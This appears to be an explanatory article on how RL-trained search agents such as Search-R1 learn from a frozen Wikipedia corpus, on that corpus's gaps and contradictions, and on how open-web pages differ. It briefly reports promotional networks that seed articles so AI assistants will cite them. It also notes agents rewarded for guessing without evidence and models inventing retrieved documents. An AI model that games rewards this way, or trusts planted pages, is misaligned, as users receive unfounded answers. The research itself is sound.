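# Training search agents on Wikipedia: how far they come to trust retrieved text

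## How a search agent is trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by writing search queries and reading the results, usually over several rounds. Many published search agents learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. During training, Search-R1, R1-Searcher and many later agents searched a frozen corpus, a fixed collection of text that stands in for a search engine's index, instead of the live web. That corpus was a copy of English Wikipedia, which is mostly accurate and fairly uniform in tone. The web pages that such agents later read are often neither, so it matters how much they trust retrieved text after training.

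The practice grew out of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up passages before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A RAG system draws on both parametric knowledge, which the model can recall from its weights, and an outside index of text, which its builders can replace with a newer one. A standard RAG system searches once and answers from the results. In a search agent, the model itself decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, as described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

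### The corpus and the retriever

Most of this work uses a corpus that predates search agents, usually called Wiki-18. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, took the English Wikipedia dump of 20 December 2018, removed tables, lists and infoboxes, and split the remaining prose into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each headed by its article's title. Lewis and colleagues used the same dump, and so did Search-R1 five years later.

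Karpukhin and colleagues built a dense retriever to find passages in the fixed copy of Wikipedia. One neural network turns every passage into a vector of 768 numbers ahead of time, and a second turns each question into a vector of the same length. The retriever returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's. For example, a keyword engine has trouble with the question of who plays the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, because the useful passage contains "the villain Sauron" instead. A dense retriever maps "bad guy" and "villain" to nearby vectors. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 dense results contained the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a standard keyword method.

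The two networks learn from pairs of questions and relevant passages, so the score measures how well a passage fits a question. It does not account for whether the passage is true, who wrote it or how old it is, which matters little in a corpus with a single publisher.

### One episode of Search-R1

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models. They took their training questions from Natural Questions, where annotators had located the answers in Wikipedia articles, and from HotpotQA, where the questions require chaining several facts. The retriever was E5, a later dense model.

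Each episode opens with a short prompt that instructs the model to reason first, search if it lacks some knowledge, and put its final answer between answer tags. The prompt allows any number of searches. Jin and colleagues kept all advice on problem-solving out of it so that any search habits would come from the training.

The paper's appendix includes a transcript from the trained 7-billion-parameter agent, and a training episode runs the same way. The question is in which city and state the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious was born. The gold answer, the one the dataset records as correct, is McComb, Mississippi. A comparison model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

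The search agent first reasons in writing that it has to identify the singer. It then writes the query "Curious fragrance information" between a pair of search tags. The closing tag stops the model, and the surrounding software extracts the query, runs the retriever, and pastes the top three passages into the text between information tags. The model then resumes writing with those passages in its context. One of them mentions Britney Spears. The agent next searches for Spears's birthplace and retrieves a passage from her own article that mentions McComb. It runs a third search, on McComb's location, and then answers.

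The third search, which Jin and colleagues interpret as self-verification, was only a weak check. The agent searched for the town, and the passage as printed covers the town's county, population and railroad origins without mentioning Spears. The claim that decided the answer came from one round of results, and the agent accepted it on first reading. The claim was correct, as claims in this corpus usually are.

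The software allows four actions per episode. Each search counts as one, and so does the answer, so this episode used all four. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a message that the action was incorrect and that the model should rethink. The failed attempt also counts as an action.

### The score and the objective

Search-R1 then scores the answer by exact match, giving 1 if the text between the answer tags is the same string as the gold answer and 0 otherwise. "McComb, Mississippi" scores 1, while "Houston" scores 0, as would "McComb" alone. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, so the agent gets no separate credit for choosing a good query or rechecking a doubtful passage.

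Training adjusts the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x; \mathcal{R})}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x; \mathcal{R}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x; \mathcal{R})\big].$$

Here *x* is a question from the dataset *D*, *y* is the whole text of an episode, *R* is the search engine, π_θ is the model in training and *r* is the score. The first term is the agent's expected score. The second is a penalty for differing from π_ref, a fixed reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Jin and colleagues set β to 0.001, a low weight. They ran 500 training steps with a batch size of 512 on eight GPUs.

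### Comparing attempts at the same question

A single score for an episode of several hundred words gives little guidance without something to compare it with. The common algorithms therefore compute an advantage, which is how much better an episode scored than expected, but they estimate the expected score differently. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average score of several attempts at the same question instead of a critic. It subtracts this average from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

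Suppose the agent makes five attempts, the number Jin and colleagues used, and two succeed. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the successful episodes and lowers it in the failed ones. Because it credits whole episodes, it reinforces a wasted query in a successful episode as much as the query that found the answer.

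If all five attempts succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the question changes the model only slightly, through the KL penalty. The same happens if all five fail. GRPO can favour one habit over another only when attempts at the same question differ in both the habit and the score.

Such unanimous groups are common. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that *K* attempts all succeed or all fail as *p*^*K* + (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the agent's chance of success on one attempt. With five attempts, this is 6% for a question the agent gets right half the time and 59% for one it gets right nine times in ten, so questions drop out as the agent masters them. *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and draws new questions until the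 batch is full. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) removes questions that produce such groups before training starts. Coelho and colleagues instead return these questions to the pool, because the agent may later succeed on some attempts at a question it always failed early on. In one of their runs, about 20% of questions went from unanimous to useful in this way.

The main Search-R1 results come from training with PPO. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, PPO reached an average exact-match score of 0.431 over seven question sets, and GRPO reached 0.350. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs. With the instruction-tuned version, GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO, 0.396 to 0.385. Most later work has still used GRPO, which Coelho and colleagues call the default starting point for training search agents.

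### Why the passages stay out of the loss

A finished episode contains both the agent's own words and the passages that the software pasted in. If the algorithm treated them alike, a correct answer about Spears would also train the model to produce the retrieved sentences about perfume and railroads. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens. Each token is marked 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from the retriever, and only tokens marked 1 enter the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They apply the same mask to the KL penalty. Without the mask, the average falls from 0.431 to 0.343 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.303 to 0.262 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

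So the agent is trained to act on retrieved passages, not to predict them. The passages are in the model's context and influence each word it writes next, but they affect its weights indirectly, through the queries, reasoning and answers that follow them and the scores those receive. The agent can therefore learn a way of handling text like Wikipedia's without memorising any more of Wikipedia.

One side experiment suggests that this way of handling text depends on what the retriever returns. Jin and colleagues varied the number of passages per query and got average scores of 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They hypothesized, but did not test, that the score drops at five because the extra passages are often irrelevant, and an agent that finds its results unhelpful or misleading may learn to use them less. If they are right, results that nearly always help should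 teach an agent to rely on them.

### R1-Searcher: paying the agent to search

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) worked on the same problem in *R1-Searcher*, but with a different reward. They started with Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion. The corpus was a 2019 dump of English Wikipedia, again in 100-word passages, and the questions came from HotpotQA and a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. They trained the models with Reinforce++, an algorithm that also uses no critic.

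Training has two stages. The first uses 350 questions, and the answer is not scored. The agent earns 0.5 for issuing at least one query and another 0.5 for keeping to the required format. Song and colleagues included this stage because some models did not search on their own. When they left it out, the Llama model skipped retrieval and answered from memory. The format rules also forbid models from writing the document tags themselves, because models sometimes filled these tags with invented documents without having sent a query.

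The second stage uses 8,148 questions and drops the payment for searching. The agent now earns the word-overlap F1 score between its answer and the gold answer, minus 2 if the format is wrong. F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the agent's answer} + \text{words in the gold answer}}$$

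Under F1, "McComb" scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67, against "McComb, Mississippi", while under exact match it scores 0. Song and colleagues tried both as rewards. On a looser measure, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the gold answer, the agent trained on F1 averaged 60.6% over three question sets and the agent trained on exact match averaged 39.7%. Search-R1 learned well enough with exact match, so the rest of the R1-Searcher set-up, where a miss scored −1, probably contributed to the size of the gap.

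They also chose questions to suit the corpus. Because the local index might not be able to answer some questions, they first ran an untrained model with that index on the candidates and sorted them by how many attempts it took to get a correct answer. Most questions in the final set took more than ten attempts. As in Search-R1, the score depends only on how the agent's answer compares with the gold answer.

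### Why researchers froze the corpus

Song and colleagues briefly explain that they chose a local Wikipedia index for training speed and cost, and they used live search for one test afterwards. *ZeroSearch* (2025) counts about 64,000 search requests in a modest training run of 200 steps. At Google's price of $5 per thousand queries, as listed in *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), a run of that size would cost about $320. A laboratory can afford one such run, but researchers repeat runs and compare variants, and the newer agents search far more. *LiteResearcher* (2026) reports 73.2 million tool calls, counting both searches and page visits, over its full training run. Those would have cost about $366,000 at Google's price, or about $73,000 at the $1 per thousand that *OffSeeker* (2026) assumes.

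Search speed matters because the model sits idle while it waits for results. *LiteResearcher* reports that its local index answers a query in about 0.15 seconds, roughly ten times faster than an online engine, and serves hundreds of requests at once.

The third reason is repeatability. A live index changes from week to week, so two groups that train on it cannot give their agents the same evidence, and a better score may only reflect better search results. With a frozen corpus, Jin and colleagues could keep the retriever, the corpus and the number of passages the same for every method they compared. Incomplete reporting reduces this benefit in practice. Xiong and Zhang (2026) complain in *SimpleWikiSearch* that many papers mention a search over Wikipedia without specifying which dump was used, how it was split or how the results were presented to the agent.

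These three reasons apply to any frozen corpus, not just Wikipedia. The index in *LiteResearcher* holds about 32 million pages from more than a million web domains, and Coelho and colleagues trained on ClueWeb22, a fixed snapshot of the web. Researchers use Wikipedia largely because earlier work had already split it into passages, existing retrievers worked on those passages, and the standard question sets had their answers there.

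### The 2025 results and the set-up's use in 2026

Strong early results made the method popular. In 2025 Jin and colleagues reported average relative gains over RAG baselines of 41% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model's average exact-match score rose from 0.304 with ordinary RAG to 0.431, so even the trained agent missed more than half the questions under exact matching. Song and colleagues reported relative gains of up to 48% on HotpotQA and 22% on 2WikiMultiHopQA over the strongest earlier method, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the same model that judged the answers. General-purpose models have since matched much of this improvement. Xiong and Zhang gave an off-the-shelf Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters a search tool over a 2026 copy of Wikipedia, and it answered 71% of HotpotQA questions correctly, against 75% for R1-Searcher,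 though the corpus and the judge were different.

The training environment has stayed current longer than the scores. Xiong and Zhang describe this style of Wikipedia corpus as widely reused, and papers from mid-2026 support this. *R²-Searcher* (2026) and *Search-GRT* (2026) both pair the 2018 dump with an E5 retriever, and *Search-GRT* also keeps the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model for a fair comparison with Search-R1. *To Answer or to Abstain* describes its search environment as identical to Search-R1's, although it returns five passages per query. In November, *What Broke & Why* (2026) still used the published 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent as the baseline to beat.

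Some developers who want an agent for the open web now train on something closer to it. *LiteResearcher* and Coelho and colleagues use frozen web pages, while *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains its search agent on a cheaper in-house search backend and evaluates it with a separate set of tools. Researchers still use Wiki-18 mainly to compare training methods, since a new method must be trained in the same environment as Search-R1 for their scores to be comparable.

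## What the Wikipedia corpora contain, leave out and get wrong

The worry about training on Wiki-18 rests on its text being clean, but "clean" covers several properties, which a corpus can have separately. A corpus is accurate if its statements are true, consistent if they do not contradict one another, neutral if it does not favour one side of a dispute, and uniform if its passages read much alike. It may describe the world on one date or on many. It is complete if it contains the evidence needed to answer the questions people ask. Wiki-18 has a single date and a uniform style, and the available measurements suggest that it is fairly accurate and consistent. It is far from complete, and its gaps affect training more often than its errors do.

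### From dump to passage

Karpukhin and colleagues extracted the text with code from an earlier question-answering system. The code removes tables, lists, infoboxes (the boxes of key facts beside an article) and disambiguation pages, which direct readers to articles with similar names. *Information Extraction From Co-Occurring Similar Entities* (2021) counts 1.1 million tables and 4.0 million lists in a dump from October 2016, and the answers to some questions appear only there. In *Pre-processing Matters! Improved Wikipedia Corpora for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2023), Tamber, Pradeep and Lin went back to the 2018 dump and restored this material as plain sentences. On Natural Questions, the share of questions with the answer in the top 20 passages rose from 77.6% to 81.1%.

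Cutting the remaining text every 100 words does further damage, as can be seen in *wiki18 100w*, a public copy of the corpus. Many passages begin in mid-sentence. Tamber and colleagues explain that when the last passage of an article falls short of 100 words, the code fills it up with text from the article's beginning. One passage on Horse Mesa Dam in Arizona therefore opens with "Mormon Flat Dam.", the end of the article's last sentence, and then starts the article again. The same passage has the sentence "The dam is long, high and was built between 1924-27", because the extraction dropped the measurements. In articles on mathematics, placeholders such as "formula_4" replace the symbols. These faults deprive the agent of information, but they do less harm than plausible wrong values would, because the gaps are obvious and seldom mislead.

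The 100-word rule also seems to have left out whole articles. Wiki-18 covers 3.2 million articles, while Tamber and colleagues got 5.6 million articles and 24.0 million passages from the same dump. They attribute the difference to articles of fewer than 100 words, which they kept and Karpukhin and colleagues apparently dropped. *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) splits the dump section by section and gets 25,992,490 passages. The same dump has therefore yielded between 21 and 26 million passages, depending on how people split it.

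The corpus behind R1-Searcher has a larger discrepancy in its reported size. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, tied eleven datasets to a single Wikipedia snapshot of 1 August 2019, with 5.9 million articles, and R1-Searcher trained on that snapshot. Song and colleagues report 29 million passages of 100 words, while Xiong and Zhang give 22,220,793 for the same snapshot and passage length. The lower figure looks like the normal result of the procedure, because *Hyperlink-induced Pre-training for Passage Retrieval in Open-domain Question Answering* (2022) reports only a little over 22 million from a dump made in March 2021, when Wikipedia was larger. Song and colleagues may have split the text by a different rule, but they specify only the length and the added titles. The gap probably has little bearing on trust, but it means that two agents "trained on Wikipedia" may have searched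 rather different collections.

All of these defects are avoidable. Xiong and Zhang built their own corpus from a June 2026 dump, with 7,189,602 articles in 10,837,506 chunks. They targeted 1,536 tokens per chunk, ended chunks at sentence boundaries, and kept tables and section headings.

### What an agent can see of the source

A reader on the Wikipedia site can follow a footnote to its source, look up who changed a sentence and when, and see a banner that warns of a problem. The agent gets none of this, because a record in *wiki18 100w* consists of a number, the article's title and the text. It has no web address, author, date or citation.

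Adding a web address to each passage would change little, because every passage comes from the same site. Xiong and Zhang's environment shows an address with each search result, but all of them are on en.wikipedia.org. To learn from experience that one kind of source deserves more trust than another, an agent needs results from sources that differ in reliability, with some sign of the difference.

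Wikipedia articles differ in quality, but *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* points out that almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every article regardless of quality. Wiki-18 appears to select articles only by length. *Information Extraction From Co-Occurring Similar Entities* describes Wikipedia's writing as focused on facts and consistent in structure because of its encyclopedic style and review by other editors. A neglected article and a carefully checked one may therefore be hard to tell apart from 100 words of running text without footnotes.

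Wikipedia's editors attach maintenance tags to some of the passages they consider speculative, inconsistent or otherwise faulty. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, note that people who prepare Wikipedia for pre-training usually strip these tags but keep the faulty text. Their remark is not specifically about Wiki-18, but that corpus's extraction code keeps only an article's prose, so the tags are presumably missing from it too.

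The tags would have been a useful but imperfect source cue. In February 2024 Hou and colleagues collected about 1,200 articles with contradiction tags. They checked 261 of the tags and judged 130 valid, so a tagged passage had about an even chance of containing a real contradiction, far higher than an ordinary passage. Some of the invalid tags may have been out of date, since editors often fix the text and forget to remove the tag.

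Hou and colleagues used the valid tags to write 253 test questions, each with two Wikipedia passages that support different answers. They then graded five language models by hand on 48 of the questions. Given both passages and no warning, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reported the conflict in 10.4% of cases. It usually gave one answer without mentioning the other. When it was instructed to watch for contradictions, the figure rose to 43.8%. GPT-4 improved only from 6.3% to 10.4%. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and none is a search agent, but the result suggests that a warning can change how a model reads a passage. An agent trained on text without tags gets no practice in using such warnings.

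### Accuracy and consistency

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, made what they believe is the first systematic estimate of how often English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 atomic facts (short statements that can each be checked on their own) at random from a dump of 1 November 2024. An agent called CLAIRE then searched the rest of Wikipedia for text that contradicted each fact. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). Semnani and colleagues call this a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

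The 3.3% is the share of sampled facts that conflict with another statement in Wikipedia, not the share that are false. When two statements conflict, the one in the sample may be the true one. If exactly one statement in each conflicting pair is false, and the sample is equally likely to include either, then about half of the 3.3% are false, or roughly one fact in sixty. The method also misses false statements about things no other article mentions. Semnani and colleagues checked Wikipedia only against itself, and measuring its error rate would require checking it against outside sources.

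Semnani and colleagues' larger collection has 331 confirmed contradictions, taken from Wikipedia's list of about 50,000 "vital" articles. Of these, 54.7% involve numbers, and in 23.0% of all cases the two numbers differ by one. Some differ by more. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's own article says he was born in February 1902, which makes him 34. Most of the contradictions look like slips rather than attempts to deceive. Semnani and colleagues also report that history does worst and mathematics much better, but this breakdown includes every flagged fact, and the checkers rejected nearly half of those.

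The figure for Wiki-18 could be lower, because CLAIRE searched tables and infoboxes as well as prose. In one published example, a sentence about a French duke conflicts with a table that dates his title 23 years too early. An agent searching Wiki-18 would never retrieve that table. On the other hand, the 2018 text may have contained errors that editors had corrected by 2024, which could raise the figure.

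Contradictions in Wikipedia carry over into the datasets built from it. Semnani and colleagues applied the same method to AmbigQA, a set whose questions are supposed to have one answer each, and found that other text in the corresponding dump contradicted the answer in 4.0% of cases. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims for testing fact-checking systems, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported were contradicted elsewhere in the dump. The label then depends on which article the annotator read. An agent that finds the other article and relies on it scores 0, even if the two articles give dates only a year apart.

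Neutrality is harder to assess than accuracy. Wikipedia requires its editors to write from a neutral point of view, but this does not guarantee that they do. A search for contradictions cannot detect slant, because an article can leave out one side of a dispute without contradicting anything. The neutrality of Wiki-18 is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one for most of its subjects. Neutrality also matters less for training than accuracy does, because the gold answers are mostly names, dates and places, and the reward seldom depends on whether the agent noticed that a passage was one-sided.

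### One date for the corpus, another for the questions

Wiki-18 is built from a single day's copy of Wikipedia. Two passages can still disagree because an editor updated one article and not the other, but the agent never sees an old and a new version of the same article, so training does little to teach it to check how old a claim is.

The single date causes more trouble when the questions were written from a different copy. When Petroni and colleagues moved their eleven datasets onto the 2019 snapshot, they looked for the original evidence for each question or claim in the new text and scored how closely the wording matched. They removed poorly matched items from the development and test sets. This removed 18% of the data on average, not counting the tasks that only link names to articles. That figure overstates the loss of facts, because an editor can reword a sentence without changing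 its meaning. Karpukhin and colleagues had the same problem with Wiki-18. They could match only 58,880 of the 79,168 training questions in Natural Questions to a passage in the corpus, and they left out the rest when they trained their retriever.

### The missing documents

Researchers who train search agents often skip this kind of filtering. To see how much this matters, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared Wiki-18 with the supporting documents listed for each answer in three question sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They found 295,331 of those documents missing from Wiki-18 but do not explain why. Two likely causes are the missing short articles that Tamber and colleagues noticed and differences between dumps, but nobody has checked how much each contributes.

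Zhao and colleagues then drew 9,000 training questions from the three sets. For 3,321 of them, or 37%, an agent could not retrieve the recorded evidence from Wiki-18. Under GRPO, an agent learns from a question only when its attempts receive different scores, so these questions would be harmless if the agent always failed them. But an agent trained with Search-R1's reward, which made eight attempts per question, answered 1,697 of the 3,321 correctly at least once and 831 of those every time. On the remaining 866, almost 10% of the training set, some attempts succeeded and others failed, although the recorded evidence could not be retrieved. Three other training methods, which also give credit for individual search steps, produced between 698 and 890 such questions.

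Zhao and colleagues suggest that these successes largely reflect correct guesses from parametric knowledge. But an agent may sometimes have found its answer in an article that the dataset does not list, since the same fact often appears in several articles. When Petroni and colleagues asked annotators to look for further evidence for answers in Natural Questions, the average number of supporting pages rose from 1 to 1.57.

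To see how the gaps affect training, Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to Wiki-18 and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 separately on the original and repaired versions. The table gives average exact-match scores over five question sets and the average number of searches per question. Every agent used the repaired corpus at test time, so only the training differs.

| Training method | Score after Wiki-18 | Score after repaired corpus | Searches after Wiki-18 | Searches after repaired corpus |
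|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7 | 49.5 | 2.23 | 1.72 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 47.2 | 1.38 | 1.62 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 49.1 | 1.67 | 2.99 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.6 | 1.79 | 2.07 |

Repairing the corpus raised scores by 2 to 6 points. The four methods are within 1.6 points of one another after training on Wiki-18, so for most of them the choice of corpus mattered more than the choice of method. The benefit is smaller when the agents also have to use Wiki-18 at test time, at about 4 points for Search-R1 and IGPO, 1 for GiGPO and none for Tree-GRPO.

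A further experiment ties the loss to the questions without evidence. Zhao and colleagues removed all 3,321 of them and trained on the remaining 5,679. The difference between the two corpora shrank to about a point or less, and neither was consistently better. Zhao and colleagues do not stress it, but agents trained on Wiki-18 with only these remaining questions scored roughly 1.5 to 4 points higher than agents trained on it with all 9,000. Removing more than a third of the training data improved every method, so the questions without evidence had taught the agents something that hurt them later.

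### Why gaps do not teach doubt

An agent learns different things from a missing document than from a false one. If the article needed to answer a question is not in the corpus, every search returns passages about something else. An attempt that guesses from memory sometimes matches the gold answer and scores 1, while an attempt that keeps searching until it runs out of actions scores 0, so training makes guessing more likely. The agent learns to ignore unhelpful passages, but it gets no practice at rejecting relevant claims that are false.

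Suppose the corpus includes the article, but the article gives the wrong birthplace and the gold answer is correct. An attempt that repeats the passage scores 0, while one that compares a second article, or trusts a correct memory over the passage, scores 1. Training on this example makes the agent more likely to question a relevant, confident statement, as it would need to do among unreliable sources.

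Training on Wiki-18 gives an agent many chances to guess without evidence but few to learn to doubt what it retrieves. Evidence was missing for 3,321 of the 9,000 questions that Zhao and colleagues sampled. If the 4.0% rate from AmbigQA applied to the same questions, about 360 would have an answer that some other passage contradicts. Fewer still would teach the agent to doubt, because the retriever has to return the contradicting passage and the agent has to believe it in some attempts and not in others. Even then, the two passages come from the same encyclopedia and look alike, so the agent gets no hint about which to reject. And if the question writer took the answer from a mistaken article, the mistake is the gold answer, and the agent loses its reward for doubting it.

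The gaps could still affect trust indirectly. An agent that has often succeeded by relying on its memory might also prefer it when a passage disagrees, which would make the agent less credulous. The search counts in the table are mixed. After training on Wiki-18, three of the four agents searched less than their counterparts trained on the repaired corpus, as one would expect if they relied more on memory, but the Search-R1 agent searched more. Zhao and colleagues did not show their agents false passages, so their results don't show whether the habit of guessing carries over when retrieved text is relevant but wrong.

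## How open-web pages differ from the training text

An agent training on Wiki-18 rarely retrieves a relevant passage that is false. *Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes local corpora as trusted, static data and the open web as saturated with misinformation. Audits from 2025 and 2026 measure parts of this contrast for four overlapping kinds of page that the Wikipedia corpora hardly contain: commercial, partisan, outdated and machine-generated.

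Most of the audits examined the pages that commercial AI search services cite. These services cite only some of the pages they retrieve, so their citations are a rough guide to the results a search agent would read.

### Commercial pages

A company that writes about its own product has a reason to leave out drawbacks and competitors. Paid articles are harder to recognise as promotion because they look like independent advice. Someone who searches for the best brand of liver-support tablets may find an article that compares several brands and puts the one that paid for the article at the top.

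Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, studied a network of accounts in China that publishes promotional articles so that AI assistants will retrieve them. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts published them, and used the names of those accounts' other clients to find more accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published about 466,000 promotional articles. In October 2026 they put shopping questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts they had identified, while the upper one counts any page that names the client, including some genuine coverage. These figures don't estimate the share in search generally, because they chose questions that the network's articles target and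 did not count articles from other vendors' networks.

Broader counts depend heavily on the questions asked and the definition of "commercial". In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), the websites of a client company and its competitors received 25% of citations in one dataset of AI answers and 49% in a second. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) reports that company-owned sites received 52% to 68% of AI engines' citations when the user wanted to buy something. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) gives 78% for corporate websites, but its data come from Ranqo, a company that tracks brands' visibility in AI answers, and the questions concern the markets of Ranqo's customers. All of these figures classify pages by owner. A manufacturer's site may be the best source for a product's price or battery size but a poor one for deciding whether to buy it.

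Many independent pages also depend on advertising. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026 and collected its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the ordinary results. At least 50.6% of the pages cited in these summaries carried display advertisements. Advertising income may influence what a page covers, but reputable newspapers carry advertisements too.

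### Partisan pages

A partisan page can mislead without containing a false sentence, because its author chooses which facts to report. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a collection of real users' questions, including one about the effect of the Trump administration's tariffs. A search on that question can return one page about protected jobs and another about higher prices. Both may be accurate, but an agent that reads only one will give a one-sided answer.

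Researchers usually measure the political leaning of each outlet, since rating every article would take too long. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) did this for an Icelandic service, using a national survey of which outlets people read and how they place themselves politically. Of 153 citations that matched a surveyed outlet, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, a modest tilt in a small sample from one system. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. An outlet with a right-leaning audience can also publish a neutral article.

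The direction of political lean in search results varies. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets, and found extreme left-leaning outliers among the domains returned by every engine except Grok. Such ratings leave out most of the web. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), they covered 20.8% of the domains in traditional results and 18.7% of those in AI Overviews. Nobody has a good estimate of how many retrieved pages are partisan.

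### Outdated pages

An outdated page was correct when its author wrote it. Another question in Allaham and Diakopoulos's set asks who the current US ambassador to Israel is. An old news report about a previous ambassador matches that query well, but its answer is now wrong.

*HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information, tested whether search engines filter out old pages. When the search ignored dates, it returned outdated documents slightly more often than relevant ones. A page can therefore match a query well and still give an outdated answer. The benchmark focuses on information that has changed, so the result does not measure the share of outdated pages in ordinary search results.

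An agent can also read an old copy of a page that has since changed. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested four AI search services on 90 public pages. It counted an answer as stale if the answer did not match the page but a control answer did. Anthropic's service gave 20 stale answers, against 3 misses by the control, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences for xAI (12 against 4), Google (17 against 13) and OpenAI (10 against 9) could be due to chance. The labelling missed about half of the stale answers, and about a quarter of the answers it flagged were not stale.

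### Machine-generated pages

A language model can write a fluent page with invented details, and the site's owner may publish it without checking. A search for how to fix a car could lead to a site like RAMIndustries.com, which *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found among Bing's results. After the release of ChatGPT, each of the site's maintenance guides opened with a stray piece of code formatting, almost certainly left over from a model's output.

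He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries between February and August 2025. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% consisted mainly of machine-generated text. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the queries. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11.

Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-generated text. Of the 19,154 pages they could read, Pangram labelled about 16% as machine-generated. Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, and ChatGPT the lowest, at 7.3%.

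The web as a whole has more AI-generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 29.5% on .com domains but about 6% on .gov and .edu domains. It was also much lower on heavily linked sites than on obscure ones, so a search engine that favours well-linked sites should return less machine-written text than a random sample of the web. These three figures are not directly comparable, because one counts sites while the others count pages, and because Visokay and colleagues include human text that a model revised.

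All three depend on detectors that make mistakes. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's test, Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts but missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same proportion of cited pages, the true share would be about 23% instead of 16%. He and Govindan's detector did well on websites they generated in 2025 but flagged none of 67 they made with an updated website builder in September 2026, so their 13.6% is also a lower bound. Visokay and colleagues tried to correct for such errors by estimating false alarms from pre-2022 pages and misses from labelled test sets, so their result depends on how well those samples represent current pages.

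These counts don't measure how many pages are false, because machine-generated pages can be accurate and many human-written pages are inaccurate. Some of the pages that Pangram flagged were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, where researchers may have used a model only to polish their English.

### Disagreement and copied errors

Web pages contradict one another because their many authors do not coordinate. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. The cited pages conflicted with one another on 1.4% of the claims. For example, one overview gave 2024 as the year of Dan Levy's film *Good Grief*, while its sources gave both 2023 and 2024.

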